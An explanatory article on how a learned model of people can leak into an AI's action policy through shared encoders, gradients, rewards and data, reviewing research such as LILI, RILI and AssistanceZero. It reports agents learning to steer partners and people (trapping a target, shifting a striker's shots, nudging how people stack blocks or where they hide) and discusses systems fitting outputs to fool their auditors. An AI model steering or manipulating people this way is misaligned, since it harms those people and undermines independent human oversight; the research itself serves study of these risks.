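# How a learned model of people can leak into an AI's policy through shared neural representations

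## How a model of people can reach the part of an AI that acts

Some AI systems include a human model, which is any learned predictor of what people do, believe, prefer or get wrong. For example, a household robot may predict where its owner will reach next, and a video recommender may predict whether a viewer will be satisfied. Designers mostly build human models to work out what people want. But the predictor often shares part of a neural network with the component that chooses the system's actions, so what it learns about people can reach that component even if no one intended it.

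A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose adjustable numbers are called weights. Its encoder is the set of layers that turn raw input, such as pixels or text, into internal features. A head is a small set of output layers that uses those features for one purpose. When several heads use the same features, they share an encoder. For example, a robot might have one head that predicts a person's next move and another that selects the robot's own.

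The policy is the part of an AI that picks actions. In reinforcement learning, training shapes the policy to earn reward, a number that scores how things went. In the usual notation, which Bista (2026) sets out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, s is a state or observation, a is an action, r is a reward and π is a policy. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

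Training also needs a loss, a number that measures error. For each weight, the training algorithm computes a slope, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The full list of slopes is the gradient, and training moves each weight a small step against its slope. The algorithm computes the encoder's slopes by working backwards from a head's output, through the head and into the encoder. An error in the human head's output therefore changes the encoder as well as the head. In joint training, the human model and the policy learn together, and each shared weight moves according to the sum of two slopes, one from each loss. Designers sometimes add a prediction about people only to improve the features, and the extra objective is then called an auxiliary prediction loss.

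### Why keep a human model for inference only

People pursue their goals imperfectly, and nobody can write down exactly how they fall short. The simplest way to infer someone's goal from their behaviour is nonetheless to assume that they pursue it perfectly. Filan (2020), introducing an interview with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, describes an alternative that Shah had tried, which is to learn people's goals and how they err at the same time.

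Suppose a person orders whatever dish a delivery app lists first on seven evenings out of ten. An assistant that assumes people always choose what they like best will conclude that the person loves those dishes. An assistant with a model of the bias can discount those orders and learn more from the other three. But the same model could also be used to sell a dish by listing it first. So a designer may want the model to be available when the system infers what the person likes, but not to the policy that arranges the list.

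In the 2019 post *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for caution about using human models in artificial general intelligence. They point out that such models capture what people approve of on seeing it, which can differ from what people would want on reflection. Their main example is a system that designs a city's mass transit. Its builders run it on invented city data and review the plans it produces. If the system knows nothing about people, a plan that looks good is decent evidence of a good plan. But if it models the builders, the plan may look good partly because it was fitted to them.

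Kumar and Garrabrant describe this in terms of mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A human model raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the human judgement that audits them, so the audit is less independent. They compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material. Avoiding human models does not fully solve the problem, since engineers who throw out bad-looking designs and rebuild the system are also selecting for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker than optimisation inside the system.

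Kumar and Garrabrant's other relevant worry is bugs. A faulty system will behave in ways its builders did not plan, and they would prefer that this behavior not depend on detailed knowledge of people. If an objective has the wrong sign by mistake, it is better for that objective to concern puzzles than human preferences. Manipulation is the danger closest to leakage. A good psychological model makes it much easier to find the mistakes a person will make or the loopholes they will overlook, so a small deviation from a design that models people may produce one that manipulates them. Kumar and Garrabrant add that both dangers shrink if the system stays independent of the information in the human model. A designer hopes to achieve that independence by using the model only for inference.

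Shah accepted much of the reasoning but disputed the conclusion. In Shah's argument, each bit of information about what people want halves the range of behaviours an AI system could have. A useful system needs many bits, and a system that has them and interprets them correctly already understands people very well. Removing the bits would also remove much of the usefulness. Oversight raises the same difficulty. If people judge how a system reasons, and not just its results, their feedback contains a lot of information about people, yet Shah expects such feedback to make systems safer. Kumar and Garrabrant had already conceded much of this. They thought it unclear how to specify useful tasks without human models, and they noted that even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever set it.

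Garrabrant later argued instead that an overseer might be able to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, but would find it much harder to tell whether a system models people for good reasons or in order to manipulate them. Shah agreed that the second task is harder but was more hopeful about oversight in general.

An inference-only human model is an attempt to satisfy both sides by keeping information about people in the system but out of the policy. This is difficult in the delivery app because the same fact that helps infer a person's tastes also helps sell them a dish. The designer therefore cannot sort the information into safe and unsafe facts, and has to control where it goes instead.

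### Routes into the policy

Information can pass from a model of people to an AI's policy in at least five ways, and blocking one may not block the others.

The most direct route is the forward one, in which the policy takes as input the features that the human head also uses, or the human head's own prediction. Any information in those inputs is then available to the policy when it chooses an action.

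The gradient route operates during training, when errors in predicting people change the shared weights and therefore the features that the policy uses. Much ordinary reinforcement learning relies on this effect. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MR.Q, an algorithm that predicts future features, rewards and the end of an episode, and sends the gradients back through a shared encoder so that the features capture how situations unfold. MR.Q's predictions are not about people, but predictions about people would change a shared encoder in the same way.

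The reward route works even if the human model and the policy share no part of their networks. The human model may compute the reward, or it may score the options in a search whose results the policy learns to copy. Either way, the policy learns which actions the human model rates highly, and after enough training, what it has learned can amount to a rough copy of that model.

A model of people can also reach the policy through the data the policy trains on. If predictions about a person decide which suggestions an assistant tries, the log of those exchanges reflects the predictions, and a policy that trains on the log learns some of them. A policy that keeps trying things on people also collects data about how they react.

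The last route is common starting weights. The policy and the model of people may be separate networks with no connection between them, yet both may begin as copies of one pretrained network. The policy then starts with whatever that network had learned about people, before any barrier is added between the two.

### Three degrees of leak

A leak happens when information that a network learned through its human model, or to improve that model, becomes available to the policy. How much the leak matters depends on how the policy uses the information.

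The mildest degree is the presence of the information somewhere in the policy's features. A probe, which is a small classifier that learns to read a property off internal features, can detect the information even if the policy doesn't use it. The middle degree is use in choosing actions. To establish use, an experimenter has to change the information, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the action changes. The most serious degree is use to influence the person, where an action earns reward by changing what the person believes, wants or does. Use without influence is often welcome, as when a robot predicts where someone is walking and steps aside.

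*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) makes a formal distinction close to the one between use and influence. It represents a decision problem as a causal influence diagram, with nodes for the agent's decision, the utility the agent maximises and the other variables, and arrows for cause and effect. A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to changes in it. This requires a path of arrows from the variable to the decision that carries useful information. A variable has an instrumental control incentive if the agent's decision could affect its utility through that variable, which requires a path from the decision, through the variable, to the utility. Both incentives are properties of the task and describe what optimal policies would do, so a particular trained network may have learned something else.

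In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a recommender earns reward for clicks, and the posts it shows can change a user's opinions and therefore what the user clicks on. This gives the recommender an incentive to alter opinions. Everitt and colleagues remove the incentive by rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts. If that model predicts what the user would have clicked before any influence, the recommender gains nothing by changing the user's opinions. It still learns from the human model, through the reward, what the user will click on.

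Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalised this into a proposal for keeping a quantity out of optimisation. They call part of the world delicate if a reward for it is hard to specify and deliberately influencing it could easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might qualify. During training, the designer scores each action by its effect on reward along causal paths that avoid the delicate part. In practice, this means computing the reward as if the delicate part had developed the way it would under some default behaviour, whatever the agent did.

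In Farquhar and colleagues' simplest demonstration, an agent is on its way to a melting ice cream. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and gets 10. An agent that optimises the path-specific objective, with the person's position as the delicate part, takes the long path and gets 1. Farquhar and colleagues then made this agent act at random one time in ten. When a random action happened to put the person in the river, the agent took the short path.

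So the proposal removes the agent's reason to move the person, but the agent still observes where the person is and acts accordingly. It also protects only things that are stable, in the sense that side effects are unlikely to damage them. In a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy. Preferences still drifted because the simulated users grow fonder of whatever they see, and even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift. A designer would also need a causal graph of the situation and a way to observe the delicate part, both of which are hard to get for something like belief.

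### One training step, worked through

A very small network is enough to show the gradient route and the forward route acting together. Its input is two numbers. The number x1 describes the task, and x2 is a cue to a person's bias. The encoder computes a single feature,

z = w1·x1 + w2·x2,

and its weights start at w = (1, 0), so at first it ignores the cue. The human head predicts 0.5z. The policy acts with probability sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1.

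The network now receives the input (0, 1), which is the cue alone. The feature z is 0, the human head predicts 0, and the policy acts with probability 0.50. If the human head should have predicted 1, half the squared error is ½(0.5z − 1)², or 0.5. Its slope with respect to z is 0.5 × (0.5z − 1) = −0.5, and because x2 is 1, the slope for w2 is also −0.5. The slope for w1 is zero because x1 is zero. One step of size 0.4 against the slope moves w2 from 0 to 0.2.

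When the same input runs again, z is 0.2. The human head has improved a little, from 0 to 0.1. The policy now acts with probability 0.55.

This calculation used no policy loss or reward. The policy changed because it depends on a number that the human head's error had changed. Training the head's weight at the same time would have made no difference on this step, since that weight's slope is proportional to z, which was zero. If the step is repeated many times with the head's weight fixed at 0.5, w2 climbs towards 2, where the human prediction is exactly right and the policy acts with probability 0.88.

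The cue is now present in z and the policy uses it. The example has no person who could react, so influence does not arise. The example also makes the effect easier to produce, because its policy has no weights of its own. A real policy typically reads many features through weights that its own loss can adjust. Training may reduce the weight on a cue to someone's bias if the cue does not help earn reward, and will probably increase it if the cue does help. The arithmetic shows that a human loss can move a policy, but experiments are needed to measure how far it moves a large one.

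### Two places for a stop-gradient

A stop-gradient lets a value pass forward through a network but blocks training signals from passing back. When one encoder feeds both a human head and a policy, a designer can put the stop-gradient between the encoder and the human head, which keeps the human loss from changing the encoder, or between the encoder and the policy, which keeps the policy loss from changing it.

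Every case in the table below starts from w = (1, 0) and the input (0, 1). For the reward step, acting on this input earns a reward of 1 and not acting earns 0. The expected reward is then sigmoid(z), which has a slope of 0.25 at z = 0. With a step size of 0.4, one step toward more reward raises w2 from 0 to 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1.

| Stop-gradient | After one step on the human loss | After one step on the reward |
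|---|---|---|
| None | w2 = 0.2; policy acts with probability 0.55 | w2 = 0.1; policy acts with probability 0.52 |
| Blocks the human loss | w2 = 0; probability 0.50 | w2 = 0.1; probability 0.52 |
| Blocks the policy loss | w2 = 0.2; probability 0.55 | w2 = 0; probability 0.50 |

If the gradients from the human loss are blocked before they reach the encoder, learning to predict the person doesn't change the encoder. One Google recommender blocks the gradients from its satisfaction model in this way. This limits the human model, because it has to use features that other objectives produced. In the small network, z stays at 0 on this input whatever the head's weight is, so the human head cannot learn anything from the example.

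Reward can still raise w2. If a person's bias makes some action earn reward, training on reward alone will cause the encoder to represent the bias. Strictly speaking, this is not a leak, because the human model supplied nothing, but a designer who wanted a policy blind to the bias still doesn't have one.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, give a reason to expect this from capable agents in general. They consider an agent that can pursue chains of up to n subgoals and that succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. By posing it choices between two goals and recording which one it goes for, they can recover the probability P of any transition in its environment, with an error of at most

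√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an event with probability one half and an agent with δ = 0.1, chains of 10 subgoals determine the probability to within 0.25, and chains of 100 to within 0.08. The result holds for any training method. If people are part of the environment, a sufficiently capable agent has learned how they respond, whether or not it has a separate human model.

That last step stretches the theorem, because people fit its assumptions badly. The proof assumes a finite environment that the agent observes fully, in which every state is reachable from every other and the transition probabilities never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that randomise, although the model recovered from a randomised agent is less accurate.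 An agent may also fail to learn rare transitions. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing useful about the transition probabilities can be recovered from an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes. The argument therefore applies more strongly to a recommender that plans for a month of viewing than to one that aims only for the next click.

Researchers have used a stop-gradient to keep the policy loss from training the encoder because they wanted better features and faster learning, not because they wanted to hide anything from the policy. In *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the algorithm's policy update is marked "stop gradient into encoder", and the encoder learns from a separate contrastive objective, which trains it to match related observations. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which introduced MR.Q,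 trains the encoder to predict rewards, dynamics and the end of an episode, and trains the policy separately on the resulting features.

In *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to control simulated bodies from images. The policy uses the encoder's features, but gradients are stopped so that the policy's loss doesn't change the encoder. The encoder learns from an estimate of long-term reward and from three auxiliary predictions: the next image, the reward over the next few steps, and its own future features. Across 28 tasks, the method did better on average than earlier methods that relied on only one kind of prediction. The tasks involve no people, but the policy learned to act well on features that other losses had built, which is what a designer of an inference-only human model is trying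 to avoid. If the encoder predicted a person's next action instead of the next image, the policy would be using features made for predicting people. Stopping the policy's gradients also doesn't keep reward out of the encoder, because in this system the estimate of long-term reward still trains it.

In the small network, blocking the policy loss leaves the probability at 0.55 after the human step, the same as with no stop-gradient. A designer could block both losses, but then some other objective would have to train the encoder, and that objective would determine whether the cue gets into z. The policy takes z as input in every row of the table. A stop-gradient affects only training signals, so removing the cue from z requires a different tool, such as a limit on what information about people the features can carry.

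## Robots that learn to predict a partner and then steer it

In the small network above, one error in predicting a person changed the policy through a single shared weight. Testing whether this matters in a large network requires a system in which shared layers are the only link between the predictor and the policy. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021) built such a system in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. The others in its environment were trained agents, not people, so it is a stand-in for a system that models humans.

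### A prediction loss on shared layers

Ndousse and colleagues put a novice agent on a 13-by-13 grid with three goal tiles. The novice earned 1 point for the first goal it reached and 1 for each later goal it reached in the right order, and it lost 1.5 for a wrong one. The tiles looked identical and nothing showed the order, so an agent on its own could find it only by risking penalties. Two expert agents moved around the same grid. The novice could watch them when they came into view, but it earned no points for copying them.

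Ordinary reinforcement learning gets little out of watching. A standard policy-gradient update adds up, over the steps of an episode, the terms

∇ log π(a_t | s_t) · R_t,

where R_t is the reward still to come. If the novice watches an expert do something useful but earns no reward itself, every R_t is zero and so is the update.

To get around this, Ndousse and colleagues added a head that predicts the next image from the current features and the novice's action. The head still produces a prediction error when there is no reward, and the gradients from that error flow back through five layers that the policy also uses. The policy never receives the predicted image. The data doesn't label which pixels belong to an expert, but the experts move, so the head has to predict what they will do to predict the next image well.

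Each version of the agent had five training runs from different random starts. Without the prediction loss, every run got stuck at a reward of 1, even with experts present, because the agent touched one goal and stopped. Agents with the loss but no experts also got stuck there. With both, most runs beat the experts, while others failed to learn. The successful novices waited while an expert incurred the penalties for finding the order, and then followed it.

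A further version reconstructed the current image instead of predicting the next one. It did better than no extra loss and worse than prediction, so part of the gain probably comes from any loss that makes the features register the experts at all. (A figure caption credits this version, and not the prediction one, with four runs out of five that beat the experts. The main text credits the prediction version with a majority, so the caption may be a labelling slip.)

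A stop-gradient between the shared layers and the prediction head would have made the shared layers learn only from reward, as they did in the agent without the prediction loss. That agent made no use of the experts, so the stop-gradient would have worked as a defence here, but the agent would have gained nothing from having experts around.

Successful novices relied on the experts as well as representing them. In one run that Ndousse and colleagues followed closely, the agent at first did well alone. After about 500,000 episodes it depended on the experts, and when they were absent it mostly stopped exploring. This change in behavior is evidence that the agent used information about the experts rather than merely representing it. When wrong goals carried no penalty, agents did not come to rely on the experts, because they could find the order alone without losing reward.

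The novice exploited the experts' willingness to explore, but it did not earn its reward by changing their behaviour, so none of this counts as influence.

### Two ways to pass on a predicted action

Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor (2019), in *Agent Modeling as Auxiliary Task for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to predict another agent's actions, using the actions it actually took as the correct answers. They compared two ways of adding a predictor to A3C, a standard algorithm whose network has an actor head, which is the policy, and a critic head, which estimates future reward.

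In the first design, AMS-A3C, the predictor is a third head. The three heads share all the earlier layers, and the prediction loss is added to the total loss with a weight λ. In the second, AMF-A3C, the network splits after its first few layers. One branch learns features for predicting the other agent, and the network multiplies these, element by element, into the features that the actor and critic use. This gives AMF an explicit channel for passing on information, in addition to the shared layers, which are the only channel in AMS.

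Both designs earned more reward than plain A3C in a carrying task with a scripted teammate and in a small version of Pommerman, a game in which players try to catch each other with bombs. Over six million games of Pommerman against a rule-based opponent, the lead over A3C became statistically significant after 3.5 million games for AMS and 5.5 million for AMF. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues did not test the two designs against each other, so this is weak evidence that full sharing works better. It is better evidence that the explicit channel is unnecessary. A designer who deleted such a channel would still have to deal with the shared layers.

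In Pommerman, if two players try to enter the same square, both stay where they are. Agents with either kind of predictor also learned to use this rule to hold the opponent in the path of the flames, which plain A3C never learned to do. The prediction loss had a weight of only 0.01 in this experiment, against 1 for the policy loss.

This is closer to influence, because the agent wins by changing what the opponent does. But it does so by obstructing the opponent's movement, and the opponent was a program that could not learn. An agent that changes what its partner decides to do next time needs a model of how the partner reacts.

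### LILI: predicting the partner's next strategy

Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020) built such a model in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, using an algorithm called LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent). LILI assumes that a robot meets the same partner over many rounds, and that the partner keeps one strategy within a round but may change it between rounds in response to what the robot did. In their running example, a driver slows down behind an autonomous car the first time it brakes for no reason, and overtakes it the next time.

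After each round the robot has a record, τ, of its own states, actions and rewards. The encoder turns the record of round i − 1 into eight numbers, z^i, which represent the strategy that the partner will use in round i. The robot never observes the true strategy, so there are no right answers to train the encoder on. Instead, a decoder takes z^i together with the robot's state and action at each step of round i, and predicts the next state and the reward. The encoder and decoder learn to maximise

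J_rep = Σ_i Σ_t log p(s_{t+1}, r_t | s_t, a_t, z^i),

which is high when what happened in each round was likely given the prediction. If the partner's strategy affects what happens to the robot, z^i has to contain something about that strategy for the decoder to do well.

The policy then chooses actions based on both the current state and z^i. A critic, which also takes z^i as input, estimates each action's long-term reward, and the policy learns to prefer actions with high estimates. This part of LILI is an existing algorithm called soft actor-critic (SAC).

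The encoder's weights, φ, learn from two sources at once:

φ ← φ − α ∇(J_Q − J_rep).

Here J_Q is the critic's error and α is the step size. The step reduces the critic's error and raises the decoder's accuracy. The decoder learns only from J_rep, and the policy's loss updates only the policy.

So LILI combines joint training with an open forward route. Reward still shapes the encoder through the critic, as in Liu and colleagues' system. The eight numbers come to describe the partner in a way that helps both to predict the round and to estimate how much reward is available.

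The encoder uses what happened in one round, including the robot's own behaviour, to predict what the partner will do in the next, so it models how the robot's behaviour changes the partner's. A robot trained to maximise reward across many rounds can use that model to steer the partner towards the behaviour it prefers. Xie and colleagues added no explicit bonus for influence.

### Trapping a target and steering a striker

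The clearest demonstration is a simulated chase in which the partner is a hidden target on a circle. The target moves 0.2 radians clockwise if the agent ends a round inside the circle, and the same distance anticlockwise if it ends outside. The agent loses more reward the farther it is from the target. It starts off-centre, so some target positions are easier to reach than others.

An earlier method, LILAC, assumes that the partner's strategy changes independently of what the agent does. It learned to move to the centre of the circle. LILI learned to alternate between ending rounds inside and outside the circle, which kept the target moving back and forth near the agent's starting point. Xie and colleagues describe this as trapping the target. LILI's final reward was −0.72, compared with −5.05 for plain SAC and −0.54 for an agent that could see the target.

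Xie and colleagues then made the target harder to predict. When they added random noise as large as the target's average step, LILI's reward fell to −1.72, which is still far better than SAC's. LILI did worse when the target had a longer memory and responded to the majority of the agent's last 11 endings. It scored −4.49 and SAC scored −5.16, even though LILI's encoder now received all 11 rounds. The researchers expect people to react to only a short history, but they did not test that.

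They also ran the method on two real robot arms playing air hockey, with one as the striker and the other as the blocker. The striker could aim left, middle or right, and a fixed rule made it aim away from where the blocker had last been. The blocker got a reward of 1 for each block and a bonus of 1 if the shot was on the left. Moving at random, it blocked 18% of shots. SAC learned to guard one half of the table and blocked 44% over its last 100 rounds. LILI blocked 91%.

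LILI also led the striker to shoot left 41% of the time, compared with about a third without steering. The striker never aimed at the same place twice in a row, so no blocker could have kept the share above 50% for long.

### Why the reward horizon matters

Xie and colleagues also trained a version called LILI (no influence). It has the same kind of encoder and decoder, and its policy also receives z^i, but its training rewards it only for the current round. In the chase, it reached the hidden target accurately in every round, wherever the target had gone, but did not try to keep it nearby. In air hockey, the striker's shots stayed evenly spread, and the average reward was 1.0 per round, compared with 1.15 for the full version.

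The reason follows from the striker's rule. Suppose a shot is coming down the middle. The blocker can stop it with either side of the paddle and earn a reward of 1. If the blocker is slightly to the right of the puck, the striker aims left next, where a block earns 2. If the blocker is slightly to the left, the striker aims right, where a block earns 1.

Both positions are worth 1 to a policy that counts only the current round, so neither is better. If the next round also counts, with an illustrative discount factor γ of 0.9 per round, standing to the right is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 and standing to the left is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. If the blocker steers perfectly forever, the gap shrinks from 0.9 to γ/(1 + γ), or about 0.47, because a left shot can follow a right one, but it stays positive for any γ above zero.

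The robot can make the same prediction in both calculations, but only one gives it credit for the striker's next move. That credit gives the robot a reason to exploit its model of the human, and it corresponds to the instrumental control incentive that Everitt and colleagues defined. With a short horizon, the incentive is absent because no path runs from the robot's action, through the partner's next strategy, to a reward included in the calculation.

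The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the policy. The critic's error also trains the encoder, so changing the reward horizon changes what the encoder learns about the partner too. But the no-influence agent found the hidden target round after round, so a poor partner model is unlikely to explain its failure to steer.

A long horizon is also not enough to produce steering. In the other simulations, a lunar lander and two driving tasks, every strategy the partner could adopt was equally good for the agent, and the full version performed the same as the no-influence one. Steering requires a partner whose reactions the agent can affect, a reward that counts those reactions, and some reactions that yield more reward than others.

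Shortening the horizon appeals to designers because it restricts the robot's incentives while leaving prediction intact. But the no-influence encoder still maps the robot's behaviour to the partner's next strategy, so anyone who later lengthened the horizon would have much of a steering system already built. The restriction also depends on the partner reacting slowly. The striker is designed to change its aim only between rounds, but a person might react within a second, and then even a reward for the current round would include the effects of that reaction. The Pommerman agents, for instance, exploited their opponent within a single game.

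Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, went in the opposite direction and rewarded influence explicitly. Their method, SILI, keeps LILI's encoder and decoder and changes the reward to

(1 − β) · (task reward) − β · (distance between the last two predicted strategies).

The weight β sets how much reward the robot gets for keeping its partner's strategy constant. This reward is meant to make learning easier, since a partner whose strategy doesn't change is simpler to respond to. In a simulated driving task, SILI was the only method to avoid all collisions. It did so by passing on the left early enough that the other car settled into the right lane.

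SILI's human model affects the policy through the reward route as well as the forward route, because the model's outputs determine part of the reward. Wang and colleagues tested SILI only in simulation, with scripted partners.

### From scripted partners to people

LILI's partners in training were scripted too. Xie and colleagues had planned a study with ten or more people, but pandemic restrictions limited their time in the lab, and a pilot found that the full version was too brittle. It had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, and it missed more often when people shot imperfectly. Blocking with the edges was probably a side effect of steering, because the striker's next shot depended on which side of the blocker the puck had ended up on, so the blocker had to stand off-centre to control that shot.

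Therefore, only the no-influence version played against a person, an expert who practised for ten minutes and also aimed away from the last block. This version stopped 29 of 40 shots, while SAC stopped 18. The result is evidence, from one player, that a partner model learned from a scripted robot can help against a human, but not that LILI can steer one.

The first result on steering people came two years later with *RILI* (Robustly Influencing Latent Intent). Parekh, Habibian and Losey (2022) trained a robot with several simulated partners who reacted in different ways. The robot's encoder takes in the last four rounds instead of one, so that the robot can work out which kind of partner it has.

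In the study, a robot arm pushed four coloured blocks across a table to a person, who stacked them into a tower. The robot earned reward for one tower, and nobody told the 18 participants which one. Within 35 rounds, RILI had learned to space the blocks so that people tended to build that tower. SILI, the comparison method, often left all four blocks at a similar distance, and people then stacked them more or less at random.

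Parekh and colleagues told participants which building rule to follow, such as working from the top down, because they worried that everyone would otherwise build from the bottom up. Given such a rule, the arrangement of the blocks largely determines the tower. The robot therefore had to discover and exploit the rule, but it did not have to change anyone's mind about how to build. The study also tested only a few people with each combination of rule and algorithm.

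To adapt RILI to new people after the initial training, Parekh and colleagues froze the policy and continued to train only the encoder and decoder. For each round, the system took a set of movements from its earlier experience, used the human model to predict the reward for each, and carried out the best one. Nothing the robot learned about the new person could enter the policy's frozen weights, but the robot still steered the person because it used the human model's predictions to choose its actions. Freezing or isolating the network labelled "the policy" is therefore a weak defence if another component is used to select the actions.

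### Steering without shared training

*Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (Parekh and Losey, 2022) extended RILI and let people choose their own strategies. In a game of tag on a screen, 22 people picked hiding places on a circle, and an agent that had never played before tried to reach them. Between rounds, people could move anywhere up to a quarter of the way around the circle. Each algorithm played 15,000 rounds in total and was not reset between people. RILI caught people 37% more often than LILI did.

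The agent always started in the upper half of the circle, so it did better when people hid there. Over the last 1,000 rounds, people hid in the upper half significantly more often with RILI than with LILI. The agent steered people who followed no assigned rule, which makes this the most relevant result in this line of work, but the evidence is weak. The 22 people played 15,000 rounds with each algorithm, or about 680 each on average, so the last 1,000 rounds probably came from only two or three people. One person's habit could explain some of the difference.

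This version of RILI also trains its parts more separately than LILI does. Parekh and Losey use one optimiser for the prediction networks and another for the policy and critic, and in their pseudocode the prediction networks learn only from the prediction loss. Reward therefore doesn't shape the human model, and prediction errors don't change the policy's weights. The policy still receives the predicted strategy, an estimate of how the person tends to change strategy, and a measure of the model's uncertainty. If the tag result holds up, those inputs were enough for steering, so blocking gradients in both directions would not have prevented it.

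LILI did poorly with a changing set of people. In a second study, 11 participants each chose blocks for a tower while a robot tried to pick the same ones. A robot trained with LILI chose the middle block 86.7% of the time, although its partners chose it in only 33.6% of rounds. The middle is a safe choice for a robot that cannot predict its partner. RILI matched people's choices more often than LILI did for 10 of the 11 participants. A policy can make little use of a human model that doesn't predict its current partner, and some of the apparent safety of the earlier systems came from that weakness.

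### Influence that lasts

People also adapt to being steered. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) found that existing methods influenced people in the first few rounds but lost that influence as people learned to avoid or ignore the robot. A driver who slows down the first few times an autonomous car cuts in may later speed up to block it.

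Sagheb and colleagues attribute the fading of influence to human models in which the rules for how a person reacts are fixed. LILI allows the partner's strategy to change, but always in the same way. Sagheb and colleagues had the robot consider many ways the person might be adapting and update its estimate of them during the interaction. They tested this approach with 11 people and a drone, and with 20 people in a driving simulator, over more than 25 rounds. It maintained influence better than the earlier methods. The fading was therefore partly due to limitations of the human models, and better models reduce it.

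Methods for influencing people over repeated interactions often make the robot unpredictable, so that people can't learn to take advantage of it. This may reduce people's trust in the robot. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, built a controller for a car that repeatedly merges in front of the same driver. It estimates how assertive or defensive the driver believes the car to be, on a scale from 0 to 1, and predicts how each manoeuvre will shift that belief. Its planner penalises erratic manoeuvres and those that make the car seem easy to take advantage of. In a study with people, the controller performed about as well as methods that rely on unpredictability, and people trusted it significantly more.

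This is plainly influence on belief, and Mun and colleagues intended it. They specified the human model and the planner by hand, and designed the planner to use the model. Nothing leaks, so the study doesn't bear on shared encoders, but it is relevant to what a policy could gain if information about a driver's beliefs reached it by accident. It also suggests that the driver would not necessarily trust the car less as a result.

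A robot that uses its model of people only for inference can still have a reason to steer them. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes robots that steer people towards situations in which their actions reveal what they are trying to do. Rewarding a system for working out what someone wants, and letting it act while it does so, gives it a reason to influence that person even if nothing else in its reward depends on them.

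## A building assistant that predicts its user and acts with one network

The robots in the previous section earned reward for goals their designers had set, regardless of what their partners wanted. An assistant has to work out what its user wants and act on it. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft, a video game about placing and breaking blocks. The same network predicts the user and chooses the assistant's actions, using almost all of the same layers for both.

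### An assistance game in Minecraft

An assistance game has two players, a human and an assistant, who receive the same reward. The reward at each step is R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), where s is the state, a^H and a^R are the human's and the assistant's actions, and θ is the human's goal. The assistant sees the history h of states and actions but not θ, which only the human knows.

Here θ is a house. The world is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 locations, and there are more than 10^400 possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work. Both players get a reward of 1 when an action brings the grid one block closer to the goal house, and −1 when an action takes it one block further away.

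Training takes far more building than people could supply, so a fixed program that can see the goal plays the user. This program is a human model that sits outside the assistant and generates behaviour. The assistant's own network contains other human models, which learn to predict that behaviour and the goal behind it without being shown the goal.

### Four heads on one encoder

The network has a policy head, a value head that estimates future reward, a goal head that predicts which block belongs at each location, and a human-action head that predicts the user's next action. The goal head and the human-action head are both human models, since one predicts what the user wants and the other what the user will do. Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

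| Loss term | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Distance between the policy head's action probabilities and those produced by a search | 1 |
| Value | Squared error in the estimate of future reward | 0.01 |
| Goal | Low probability on the true goal | 3 |
| Goal stability | Drift from the goal predictions made when the data was collected | Rises from 0 to 30 |
| Human action | Low probability on the action the user took | 1 |

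The stability term is there because the goal head tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently.

The paper's appendix describes an encoder of eight layers, two of which carry memory from step to step, that turns the input into 64 numbers for each location in the grid. All four heads use these numbers, and each head adds only two small layers of its own. One convolution in the encoder recomputes each location's 64 numbers from those in the 5 × 5 × 5 neighbourhood around it, which takes 64 × 64 × 125 = 512,000 weights. The whole policy head has about 6,000 weights, if its middle layer also produces 64 numbers per location.

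The human-action loss has the same weight as the policy loss, whereas in the Pommerman experiment it had a hundredth of the weight. Laidlaw and colleagues describe no stop-gradient, so errors in predicting the user change the features that the policy uses. The human-action head also works as a probe, since those features contain information about the user's actions to the extent that the head predicts them correctly.

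### How a search carries predictions into the policy

The other route runs through the policy's training targets. AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, which plans with Monte Carlo tree search. Before each move in training, the assistant simulates 100 possible continuations. Each one goes like this:

1. The search picks the assistant action with the highest value of Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √(ΣN) / (1 + N(h, a)). Q is the average reward found so far after that action, π is the policy head's probability for it, N counts how often the search has tried it, ΣN is the total number of tries and c is a constant.
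2. It draws a user action at random from the human-action head's predictions.
3. It works out the resulting grid and estimates the reward by averaging over the goal head's predictions.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a new position, where the value head estimates the remaining reward. That estimate then updates Q for every action on the way there.

The search ends with a probability for each action, proportional to N^1.5, and the policy head learns to copy those probabilities.

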